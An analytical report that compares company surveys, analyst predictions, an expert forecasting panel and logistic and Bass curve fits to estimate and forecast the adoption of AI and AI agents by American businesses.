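Delegation to AI can grow quickly within a company. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude "leads" work when it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, with human oversight. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's busiest internal platform. Anthropic's models also improved during those months, so we cannot tell from this growth how much of the earlier gap was overhang.

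### Asking companies about agents

Surveys of companies in 2026 produced headline figures from 15% to 95.4%. The highest comes from the market research firm IDC, which found that 95.4% of enterprises had deployed agents by July 2026, in an average of 11 production workflows (live rather than trial), according to IT-Online. By that definition, a company could presumably qualify with one agent that sorts support tickets.

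IDC's other figures are much lower. In an IDC survey of 1,146 business leaders, also covered in IT-Online's article, 46% of firms with 1,000 to 4,999 employees and 40% of larger firms had deployed agents across several departments. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) presents earlier rounds of the survey series that produced the 95.4%. In November 2025 and March 2026, under a third of enterprises had agents in production across several business areas, and about half were still evaluating or piloting them. A change in the question or the sample could explain much of the rise by July more easily than nearly all of that half putting agents into production.

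The 15% comes from Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), which surveyed 501 senior leaders in the United States between April and June. It found that 42% were testing agents or had a few deployments, 43% were expanding them across functions, and 15% had scaled up to many co-ordinated agents. Deloitte surveyed only organisations that were at least piloting agents, so the share of all companies that had scaled up must be lower than 15%.

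IDM's *Governance Gaps Stall AI Agent Adoption* reports a survey by Gartner, another research firm, of 360 managers of business software. Gartner questioned them in May and June 2025, at organisations with at least 250 employees in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. It found that 75% were piloting or deploying some form of agent, but only 15% were deploying, piloting or even considering agents that work without human oversight. The match with Deloitte's 15% is a coincidence, because Deloitte's figure describes the scale of deployment rather than the autonomy of the agents.

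These results conflict less than they appear to. In Deloitte's survey, 58% of companies had agents in more than one function (43% plus 15%). Applying that share to the three-quarters of large companies that Gartner found were at least piloting agents in 2025 gives about 44% of all large companies, close to IDC's figures of 40% and 46% for several departments. This is only a rough check, because the samples differ and the share piloting has probably risen since 2025, but it suggests that a little under half is a reasonable estimate of the share of large companies with agents in more than one function.

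Growth figures from small surveys need similar care. CIO Dive reports that the share of companies deploying agents in KPMG's quarterly survey was 11%, 33% and just over 40% in the first three quarters of 2025. The third-quarter survey had 130 respondents, all from American organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. A sample of that size has a margin of error of eight or nine points. If the earlier rounds were about as large, the jump from 11% to 33% is real, but the rise to just over 40% could be chance. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) puts the share above 50% in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter's survey covered 204 leaders, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026).

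| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, July 2026 | Enterprises | Agents in production workflows | 95.4% |
| Gartner, May–June 2025 | 360 software managers, firms with 250 or more employees | Piloting or deploying any agent | 75% |
| KPMG, April–May 2026 | 204 US business leaders | Deploying agents | above 50% |
| IDC, reported in 2026 | Business leaders, firms with 1,000 or more employees | Agents across several departments | 40–46% |
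| Deloitte, April–June 2026 | 501 US leaders, only firms already piloting agents | Many co-ordinated agents at scale | 15% |
| Gartner, May–June 2025 | The same 360 managers | Considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 15% |

These figures do not describe small firms. The Census Bureau's late-2026 rate of about 25% covers firms of all sizes and counts any kind of AI, including agents. The share of all American firms that use agents should therefore be below 25%, unless many firms use agents without recognising them as AI. A regulator who applied IDC's 95.4% to all American firms would get nearly four times that ceiling.

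### A checklist for claims about agents

SnapLogic, which sells software that connects agents to business systems, surveyed 1,000 IT decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany for *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026). Its main finding is that 85% are already deploying agents at scale or are fully prepared to do so.

- **What counts as an agent?** A chatbot that searches company files and a system that pays invoices may both qualify.
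- **What stage does the figure describe?** SnapLogic's 85% combines companies that run agents at scale with companies that feel ready to, so it does not reveal how many run them.
- **Who could take part?** SnapLogic surveyed enterprises, and Deloitte excluded companies that had not started a pilot. Neither result applies to businesses in general.
- **What is the unit?** Firms, projects, downloads, sessions and tool calls can all grow at different rates.
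- **How much can the agent do without approval, and who chose that setting?** A new default can raise measured autonomy overnight.
- **Did the question, sample or product change since the last figure?** If so, the difference between the two figures is not a growth rate.
- **Does the headline match the finding?** SnapLogic's headline says that 54% abandoned "agentic AI projects", while the text says "AI projects", which could include a failed chatbot.

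## Forecasting by asking firms, analysts and experts

Once a planner has a baseline, the quickest way to get a forecast is to ask people what they expect. In the United States, firms tell the Census Bureau whether they plan to use AI in the next six months. Market research companies such as Gartner and IDC publish predictions about agents several years ahead, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from several hundred experts. The firms have the best record, but they look only six months ahead. Most of the analysts' predictions are too vague to score. The experts have repeatedly underestimated what AI can do, and few of their forecasts of how much people will use it can be checked yet.

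### Firms' plans for the next six months

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. It uses data from the Census Bureau's business survey for 2023 to 2026. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at close to the expected rate. The BEA's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, reports an average error within 2 percentage points, with wide variation between industries.

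An error of 2 points is large when the share of firms using AI usually moves by only 2 to 4 points in six months. Under the survey's old question, the share rose by 3.9 points in the year to autumn 2025, or about 2 points every six months, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by about 2 points each time. Firms' plans are worth collecting only if they predict AI use more accurately than that.

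When firms plan an increase in AI use, their plans are more accurate than a no-change forecast if the actual rise is more than half the planned one. For example, if 18% of firms use AI and 22% plan to be using it later, the plans are more accurate if the later figure is above 20%.

| When firms made the plans | What they planned | What happened | Actual rise as a share of planned rise | Better forecast |
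|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | Growth of more than a quarter | Growth of 14% | At most 56% | About equal |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% of firms | About 9% by the end of June | About 100% | Firms' plans |
| Around the end of 2025 | From 18% to 22% | Just over 21% | About 80% | Firms' plans |
| Spring 2026 | From 20% to 23% | 24% to 25% in the autumn | Over 100% | Firms' plans |

The 2023 figures and the 21% come from TechInformed's report on the working paper, the early 2025 figures from the Federal Reserve (2026), and the planned 22% from Bonney and colleagues. The last row is less certain. The Census Bureau reported that between December 2025 and early May 2026 actual use ranged from 17% to 20% and expected use from 20% to 23%, and the row is based on the assumption that the highest figures are from the latest weeks. The Bureau also renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in its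 questions before the autumn result came in.

Firms' plans have clearly beaten the no-change forecast since 2025 but barely beat it, if at all, in 2023, though four comparisons are too few to rule out luck. Highfill and Samuels think firms may be learning to judge where they can use AI, but they want a longer series before calling the improvement a trend.

Firms' plans can also show a change in the pace of AI adoption before it happens. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb faster in August 2024, while actual use was still growing at its old rate. Growth in use sped up at the beginning of 2025, about when the plans implied it would. Extending the past trend in use would have missed the acceleration.

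The plans are much less reliable for single industries. Goldschlag reports that in November 2025, firms in education, wholesale trade and manufacturing expected their rates to rise by 5 or 6 points within six months, while firms in finance and professional services expected a rise of about 3 points. But industry figures have standard errors of 1 to 3 points. If the planned rate and the later actual rate each have a standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a planned rise of 3 points could easily be noise. Rates in finance and professional services in fact rose faster than firms had planned. A regulator of one industry should average several rounds of the survey before drawing conclusions from the plans.

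Like the figures for current use, the plans cover only whether a firm will use AI, not how much.

### What firms expect AI to do for them

Firms seem to be worse at forecasting the effects of AI than their own use of it. Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia what AI had done at their firms in the previous three years. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%.

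These three figures are consistent, since 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer workers is about 1.5% more output per worker. This suggests that the executives considered their answers, but not that their forecasts are accurate. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over the same period. In a firm of 1,000 people, that would be five more jobs, compared with the seven fewer that executives expected.

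Nobody can check either forecast until about the end of 2028. The executives have seen almost no effect so far, but they could still be right, because most of their firms had only begun to use AI. They could also be repeating what suppliers have told them. A planner who needs a figure for jobs lost by 2028 can use the 0.7% as one scenario, but not as a measurement.

Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with later outcomes in their industries. Industries where more firms wanted to automate labour did not see a statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to growth, TechInformed reports. Industries where more firms wanted to widen their range of products had faster productivity growth. This is weak evidence about generative AI, because the data cover whole industries, where AI users were a small minority, and AI in 2016 could not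 do writing tasks that generative AI does now. But it is a reason not to treat a firm's motive for using AI as a forecast of the result.

### What Gartner and IDC predicted about agents

Planners encounter analysts' predictions most often, because news stories and sales presentations repeat them. In a June press release, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. In August, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise software applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%.

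The second prediction is due this month, and nobody outside Gartner can score it. Scoring it would require a list of enterprise applications, a test for what counts as an agent, and a count of the applications that include one. The release defines an agent only loosely, as something that can carry out complex tasks from start to finish. Gartner warns that many suppliers relabel chatbots and assistants as agents, and it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones. If relabelled products are counted, the prediction could come true even if few applications include real agents.

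The headline of the August release gives 40%, but the text below it gives "up to 40%", which any lower share would also satisfy. In June, Gartner had forecast agentic AI in 33% of enterprise applications by 2028, so within two months it had raised the share and brought the date forward by more than a year. The "task-specific agents" of August may be a looser category than agentic AI, but Gartner doesn't explain the difference in either release. Gartner also edited the August release after publishing it. Gartner (2025) originally forecast that agents would bring in about 30% of enterprise application revenue by 2035. The 5 September version calls this a "best case scenario", so anyone quoting the original presents Gartner's most optimistic case as its forecast.

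Gartner's cancellation prediction has another year to run. The only survey Gartner cites beside it is a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, of whom 19% said their organisation had made significant investments in agents and 42% conservative ones. The poll did not ask about cancelled projects, and people who attend a webinar on agents are not a representative sample of companies. To score the prediction, someone would have to list the projects running on a given date, follow them to the end of 2027, and decide whether a pilot that ended on schedule counts as cancelled. SnapLogic's finding that 54% of enterprises have abandoned projects doesn't help, because a company that dropped one project out of twenty would count toward the 54%.

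Even so, this is probably the more useful of Gartner's two predictions, because it is a reminder that some pilots are abandoned. A regulator who counts this year's pilots shouldn't assume that all of them will become deployments next year.

IDC's predictions are bolder. IDC (2025) forecast in October that by 2026, 40% of job roles in the Global 2000, roughly the world's 2,000 largest companies, would involve working with AI agents. Gallup found that in August 2026 only 32% of American employees used any kind of AI at work at least a few times a week. Large companies use more AI than others, but on an ordinary reading the prediction has probably still failed. IDC could defend it by reading "involve" loosely enough to include a job where an agent sorts the support tickets that an employee opens.

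IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) forecast in December that there would be more than 1 billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That implies about 25 million agents in 2025 and growth of about 2.5 times a year. IDC also expects agents to carry out 217 billion actions a day by 2029, or about 200 per agent. The count comes from IDC's own model, so only IDC can say what an active agent is and whether the forecast has come true.

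| Made by, and when | Prediction | Due | Could an outsider score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, August 2025 | 40% of enterprise applications include task-specific agents | End of 2026 | No, without a list of applications |
| IDC, October 2025 | 40% of Global 2000 job roles involve working with agents | 2026 | No, "involve" is undefined |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Companies cancel over 40% of agentic projects | End of 2027 | Only by following a fixed set of projects |
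| IDC, December 2025 | Agent use in the Global 2000 rises tenfold | 2027 | No, the starting figure is IDC's |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | 2028 | No, nobody counts work decisions |
| IDC, November 2026 | 70% of the Global 2000 can continuously verify agents' decisions, up from 14% | 2028 | Yes, if IDC repeats and publishes its survey |
| IDC, November 2026 | 75% of Global 2000 supplier contracts have liability clauses for agents' actions | 2028 | Yes, by sampling contracts |
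| IDC, November 2026 | 60% of the Global 2000 run most business processes "AI-first" | 2029 | Hardly, the term is too loose |
| IDC, October 2025 | 45% of organisations orchestrate agents at scale | 2030 | Depends on the meaning of "at scale" |

The November 2026 predictions come from IDC's latest annual forecast, which IT-Online summarises. The forecast contains 250 predictions, so some will come true by chance, and IDC can choose which ones to mention later. A fair record would score all of them.

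How close the prediction in the last row is to being met depends on what "at scale" means. If having agents in several departments counts, firms with 1,000 to 4,999 employees were already just above the 2030 figure in IDC's own 2026 survey, at 46%, and larger firms were a little below it, at 40%. Under a stricter definition, adoption would be much further below the predicted level.

Gartner and IDC both have commercial reasons to publish striking numbers. Gartner sells research, advice and conferences to executives, and in its August release it warned software companies that they had three to six months to settle their strategy for agents. Gloomy forecasts can sell research too, and in its June release Gartner directed clients to a report on how to avoid failure with agents. IDC describes itself as a media, data and marketing services company, and its December article is addressed to technology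 suppliers, who have an interest in the surge in demand it predicts.

Sometimes the interest is more direct, as when Microsoft, which sells tools for building agents, showed customers a slide with IDC's projection of 1.3 billion agents by 2028. The small print on the slide (Microsoft, 2025) discloses that Microsoft sponsored the IDC document behind the projection. Seven months after that document, IDC's new model projected just over 1 billion agents by 2029. Sponsorship doesn't prove that a forecast is too high, but a customer who read only the large print would have mistaken a supplier's sales material for an independent estimate.

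Planners can still use these predictions by rewriting them as questions that can be answered. Gartner's 40%, for example, could become: "On 31 December 2027, how many of the 100 business applications that our ministry and its suppliers use most will include a feature that changes a record or sends a message without a person approving each step?" A junior official could answer that in a few weeks. The answer would describe the software that the ministry has to deal with, which Gartner's figure does not.

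### How the expert panel works

LEAP is a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how they recruited 339 experts of the kind that policymakers would consult, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at policy organisations. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Only 20 of the people from industry work for one of five leading AI companies.

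The institute puts the same questions to 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to 1,400 members of the public. The survey began in June 2025 and the institute plans to continue it through 2028, so it will eventually be able to compare these groups' accuracy.

For most numerical questions, each expert gives three figures and writes down the reasons. An expert who answers 9%, 18% and 30%, for example, thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the result will be below 9%, an even chance of it being below 18%, and a three-in-four chance of it being below 30%. The headline figure is the median of the experts' middle answers, so half the panel expected more and half expected less. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

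The most useful question for deployment asks what percentage of American work hours will be assisted by generative AI, as estimated by a future round of the St. Louis Fed's study or a similar one. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page, reproduces the wording. The median expert answered 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. In a 40-hour week, 18% is about seven hours. The public's median for 2030 was 10%.

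This is a good forecasting question because it specifies the source that will be used to resolve it, and that source is still active. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative survey to measure how workers use generative AI in their jobs.

But before the experts answered, the institute gave them a baseline that was probably too low. It told them that generative AI assisted 2% of work hours, a figure from an early version of the study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%, so the panel's forecast for 2025 was about equal to the revised estimate for the year before. Yotzov and colleagues found that American employees used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week, which suggests that the forecast for 2025 was only a little low.

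The low baseline matters more for the 2030 forecast of 18%. If the experts thought in percentage points, they expected a rise of 16 points, which would give about 20% from the corrected baseline. If they thought in multiples, they expected a ninefold rise, which would give about 37%. We don't know how they reasoned or what they would have forecast from the correct baseline, so planners should treat 18% as the lower end of the panel's likely central forecast.

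The question also doesn't measure autonomy, because it counts only hours in which people work with AI. An accountant who spends one hour supervising ten agents adds one assisted hour, and agents that work overnight without anyone present add none. Hours assisted by AI could therefore level off while agents take over more work.

### The panel's record so far

Experts have underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. However, the test had only 15 problems, according to a note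 beneath the article. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but by less than "five years early" suggests.

The next miss came in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The survey used METR's measure, which expresses a task's length as the time it takes a human. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase from 1.5 hours was 84% of what the median expert had expected over more than eight months.

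In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at that success rate by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The May result is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which forecasters gave probabilities for future scores on three tests of AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the actual results. Superforecasters, whose good record in predicting geopolitical events did not help much here, had assigned only 9%, 7% and 20%.

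Forecasts of AI are not always too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that another group's forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The one large exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters who explained their answers had reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might worry the public.

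By spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both gave more weight to AI matching the most important technologies in history by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The average shift was only 0.2 points for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters, on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8.

The forecasts that proved too low were all of test scores, so they are not enough reason on their own to raise the forecast of working hours. Use also depends on budgets, approvals and habits, and when firms first forecast their own use of AI, in 2023, they overestimated it. The low baseline is a better reason to plan for more than 18%.

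### A share of the panel reported as a probability

One of LEAP's best-known results was based on a misreading of its own question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. According to the first version of the results, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

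However, the institute had asked the panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. A reader of the announcement compared this with an election forecast, where a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning the election, but certainly not a 55% chance.

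The share of a panel expected to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress. An expert might give rapid progress only a 10% chance, but expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 16% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people disagree about what they have lived through. That expert would forecast a share of 10% × 90% plus 90% × 16%, or about 23%. The published figure is therefore compatible with a belief of 10%, or with a belief of 23% if the expert thinks the panel will judge unanimously and correctly. We cannot tell from the answers which the experts meant, and some may have misread the question and given a probability.

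The institute corrected the wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Asking experts to predict the panel's answers lets the institute poll the panel in 2030 and score each prediction, which it could not do for a private belief about "rapid progress". Also asking experts for their own probability of the rapid scenario would have avoided the confusion.

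This error matters little for deployment planning because the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it. But older articles still quote the 23% as a probability. When an expert forecast matters to a decision, it's worth reading the question as the experts saw it. This takes a few minutes and would have caught the error.

### Matching the source to the decision

Suppose an American state wants to open a helpline for businesses that use AI, decide whether its purchasing contracts need rules on AI agents, and set a training budget for 2030.

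Firms' plans are the right source for forecasting demand for the helpline, which opens in six months. If 25% of the state's firms use AI now and 28% plan to be using it by then, the state can staff the helpline for 28%, allow for an error of 2 percentage points either way, and check the figure in six months. Because state samples are small and the Census Bureau withholds some of the results, the state may have to apply the national increase to its own current rate.

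Analysts' predictions can suggest what to look for in supplier contracts. IDC forecasts that 75% of large companies' supplier contracts will cover agents' actions by 2028. The lack of such terms is a real gap that a purchasing office can check for, though the forecast is no basis for a budget. The state could ask its twenty largest suppliers whether their software includes agents, what those agents can change, and who pays for a mistake. Their answers would be better evidence than the forecast, and the state would need them anyway to write contract terms covering agents.

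LEAP deserves the most weight in setting the training budget, because neither the firms nor the analysts offer a usable forecast of how much people will work with AI in 2030. The median expert gave a 75% chance that generative AI would assist at least 9% of work hours by then. The state could commit money now for 9%, prepare courses for 18%, and make sure it can expand them if use heads towards 37%. That range is wide, and choosing one kind of expert won't narrow it. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists question by question, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce.

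## Forecasting by fitting an adoption curve

A planner can also forecast without asking anyone, by fitting a curve to past adoption rates and extending it. Use of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. For American firms, this method gives a fairly firm forecast for one year ahead. The forecast for 2030 depends mostly on the ceiling, which the planner has to assume.

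### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic, in which the ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that will adopt but haven't yet grows by the same factor every year. Suppose 10 of a town's 100 firms use AI, all 100 eventually will, and the ratio doubles each year. The ratio is now 10/90, or 0.11. Next year it is 0.22, which means 18 firms use AI, and the number rises to 31, 47, 64 and 78 in the years after that. The number of new adopters climbs from 8 a year to 17 and then falls, because fewer firms are left. Growth is fastest when adoption reaches half its ceiling, which is 50 firms here.

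The logistic curve is F(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where F(t) is adoption at time t, L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of L, and k is the growth rate. The ratio of F to L − F, the adoption still to come, grows by a factor of e^k a year, so if it doubles every year, k is about 0.7.

The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model in 1969 that also includes reasons for adopting. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of such models, give his equation as:

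dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, dF/dt is the rate at which that share grows, and 1 − F is the share still to adopt. Each year a fraction p of the remaining firms adopt independently, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. A further fraction, qF, copy earlier adopters, so this fraction grows as more firms adopt.

With invented values of p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, 2% of firms a year adopt at the start. Once a quarter have adopted, the remaining three-quarters adopt at a yearly rate of 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 12%, which is 9% of all firms. Adoption is fastest after (ln q − ln p)/(p + q) years, about seven here. If nobody adopts independently (p = 0), the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with a growth rate of q.

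Both models assume that the ceiling stays fixed and that no one who adopts later stops.

### A forecast from two measurements

Allen puts the share of American firms using AI at about 18% at the end of 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports the latest figure as 25.0%, from Goldman Sachs's December tracker.

The ratio of firms using AI to firms not using it grew from 18/82 in 2025 to 25/75 in 2026, a factor of about 1.52. If every firm will eventually use AI and the ratio keeps growing by that factor each year, it will reach 0.51 in December 2027, or 34% of firms, and 1.77 in December 2030, or 64% of firms.

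If only half of firms will ever use AI, the ratio of firms using it to firms that have yet to adopt it rose from 18:32 to 25:25, a factor of about 1.78. Continued growth at that rate gives 32% adoption in December 2027 and 45% in December 2030.

| December | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 (measured) | 25% | 25% |
| 2027 | 32% | 34% |
| 2028 | 38% | 43% |
| 2029 | 42% | 54% |
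| 2030 | 45% | 64% |

The one-year forecast hardly depends on the ceiling, because both curves pass through the same two measurements and separate little in a year. With the lower ceiling, adoption is already halfway up the curve, so the yearly gain shrinks from 7 points now to 3 points in 2030, whereas with the higher ceiling it grows to about 10 points. In a state with 100,000 firms, a regulator would deal with about 32,000 to 34,000 firms using AI in 2027 and 45,000 to 64,000 in 2030.

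The near-term forecasts from both curves are close to what firms expect. Lichtenberg reports that 28.2% of firms expect to use AI within six months, and both curves forecast about 29% for June 2027.

The data are not yet sufficient to determine the ceiling. Adoption is already above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Lichtenberg, and most workplaces with more than 250 staff plan to be using AI by mid-2027. But adoption is now growing more slowly in workplaces with fewer than ten staff, and small firms are so numerous that they largely determine the firm-weighted ceiling. The two curves will be only about 2 points apart at the end of 2027, which is within the survey's likely error. By the end of 2028 they will be more than 5 points apart, and a planner should be able to tell which is closer to actual adoption.

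Using the Bass model instead requires another assumption, because two measurements are not enough to determine how much adoption is independent and how much is copying. If all of it is copying, the result is the logistic forecast of 34% in 2027 and 64% in 2030. If all of it is independent, the two measurements imply that about 8.5% of the remaining firms adopt each year, which gives 31% in 2027 and 48% in 2030, even with a ceiling of 100%. Any mixture of the two gives a forecast in between.

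### What a small measurement error does

The 18% and 25% figures are rounded, and their dates are approximate. A more careful fit can use *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that tracks the Census Bureau's survey. It gives 17.3% for 3–16 November 2025 and 24.6% for 21 September–4 October 2026, two rounds 46 weeks apart with the same question wording.

The table below includes this refit. Its other rows keep the 2025 figure at 18% and raise or lower the 2026 figure by 2 points.

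| Measurements used | 2027, ceiling 50% | 2027, ceiling 100% | 2030, ceiling 50% | 2030, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, then 23% | 28% | 29% | 41% | 51% |
| 18%, then 25% | 32% | 34% | 45% | 64% |
| 18%, then 27% | 36% | 38% | 48% | 75% |
| 17.3%, then 24.6% after 46 weeks | 35% | 38% | 47% | 73% |

The 2027 forecast depends more on the measurements than on the ceiling. A 2-point error in the latest figure moves it by about 4 or 5 points, while halving the ceiling moves it by 1 to 3 points. The 2030 forecast is sensitive to both. With a ceiling of 100%, if the latest figure and the 2025 figure are each off by 2 points in opposite directions, the 2030 forecast could be anywhere from 38% to 84%.

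An error of 2 points is realistic. IBTimes UK reported that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose by 4.3 points when the Census Bureau renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in October. If half of those extra firms do use AI, the published rate is about 2 points too low.

Fitting the curve to every round since November 2025, about two dozen so far, would average out much of the random noise, but it would not correct an error that affects every round since October.

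### Joining two series that do not match

A longer series normally makes a better fit, but the Census Bureau changed the wording of its question in November 2025, so earlier figures may not be comparable with later ones. Goldschlag gives 4.6% for the beginning of 2024 and 10% for September 2025 under the old question. Fitting a curve with a ceiling of 100% through that 10% and the 25% for December 2026 gives forecasts of 45% for December 2027 and 92% for December 2030.

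Most of this extra growth comes from the new question. The logistic growth rate was about 0.50 a year within the old series and is 0.42 to 0.50 within the new one, depending on which measurements the planner uses. Measured across the join between the two series, it appears to be 0.88. Planners can compare the growth rates from the two periods, but they should start the curve from the new series alone.

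Noise can also make adoption appear to have reached its ceiling. In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart that seemed to show AI use declining among large firms. In Willison's recreation of the chart, the rate for firms with 250 or more employees fell from about 14% to 12% over the summer. A curve fitted at that point would have levelled off near 14%. Under the new question, the rate for firms of this size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, so adoption had not reached its ceiling.

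### Ceilings that rise as models improve

The ceiling on AI use depends partly on what AI can do. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) defines the ceiling as the share of tasks on which the system leaves its user better off, after accounting for errors, time spent and interruptions.

Suppose an agent saves a shop $4 for each refund it handles correctly and costs it $20 for each one it gets wrong, and checking each refund costs $1. If the agent is right 85% of the time, the shop loses an average of 60 cents per refund (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 20 − 1). At 95%, it gains $1.80. A better model would make this task and every task like it profitable to automate at about the same time, raising the adoption curve's ceiling.

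A rising ceiling can change a forecast a lot. If the ceiling stays at 50% until the end of 2028, better agents then raise it to 80%, and the ratio keeps growing at the same pace, about 59% of firms use AI in December 2030 instead of 45%.

Some researchers therefore propose a sequence of curves, one for each generation of the technology. Langrené and colleagues describe an early version, published by Norton and Bass in 1987, in which the second generation draws both new buyers and people who switch from the first, so the first can decline while the total keeps growing. For AI, the generations might be chatbots, then assistants connected to a firm's own files, then agents. A firm that moves from a chatbot to an agent would not change the Census Bureau's adoption rate, because it was already a user. Successive curves may therefore be more useful for forecasting intensity of use, but they need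 separate yearly counts for each generation, which do not yet exist for AI.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual companies. It models each company's use of AI as three overlapping logistic curves, with an industry ceiling that rises with model test scores and METR's time horizon. Barr sets the third curve to grow 30% more slowly than the second because tests of agents showed limited autonomy. There is little evidence for this version. Barr assumed many of the parameters and personally scored some of the company data. In the one check against outcomes, which covered ten companies, those with higher scores in 2021 tended to have larger gains in profit margin by 2023. This does not show that adoption follows three curves.

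### Booms and busts

Logistic and Bass adoption curves never fall, and neither does a sum of them, so a forecast that adds up successive waves of adoption cannot show a decline in the share of firms using AI. The measured share can decline, because the Census Bureau asks firms about their use in the previous two weeks, and a firm that has stopped using AI will answer no.

Alpay and Alpay propose a curve that combines use out of novelty, which fades, with use because the tool helps, which grows. If novelty fades quickly enough, use dips before it recovers. Their main real example is a document-analysis tool that a large company offered to 1,200 office workers. They report that the two-part curve fitted weekly use over 18 months better than the logistic and Bass curves did, with a low point in week 18 and a dip of 7.8% of users.

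Those results don't follow from the published formula. With the published parameters, the low point comes in about week 5, and use falls only from 22.5 to 22.3. Most of the other tests use synthetic data, which cannot show how real firms behave. The idea that novelty wears off is plausible, but this is not good evidence for it.

In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) model how a whole market might collapse. They simulate ten linked technologies, each of which grows along a logistic curve whose ceiling rises as related technologies develop. They then add supply and investment. Demand attracts investment, investment increases supply, and supply uses up demand. When investment and diffusion between technologies are both low, the market stabilizes. With the same investment but five times the diffusion, it goes through irregular booms and busts that generally grow larger until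 demand falls to zero.

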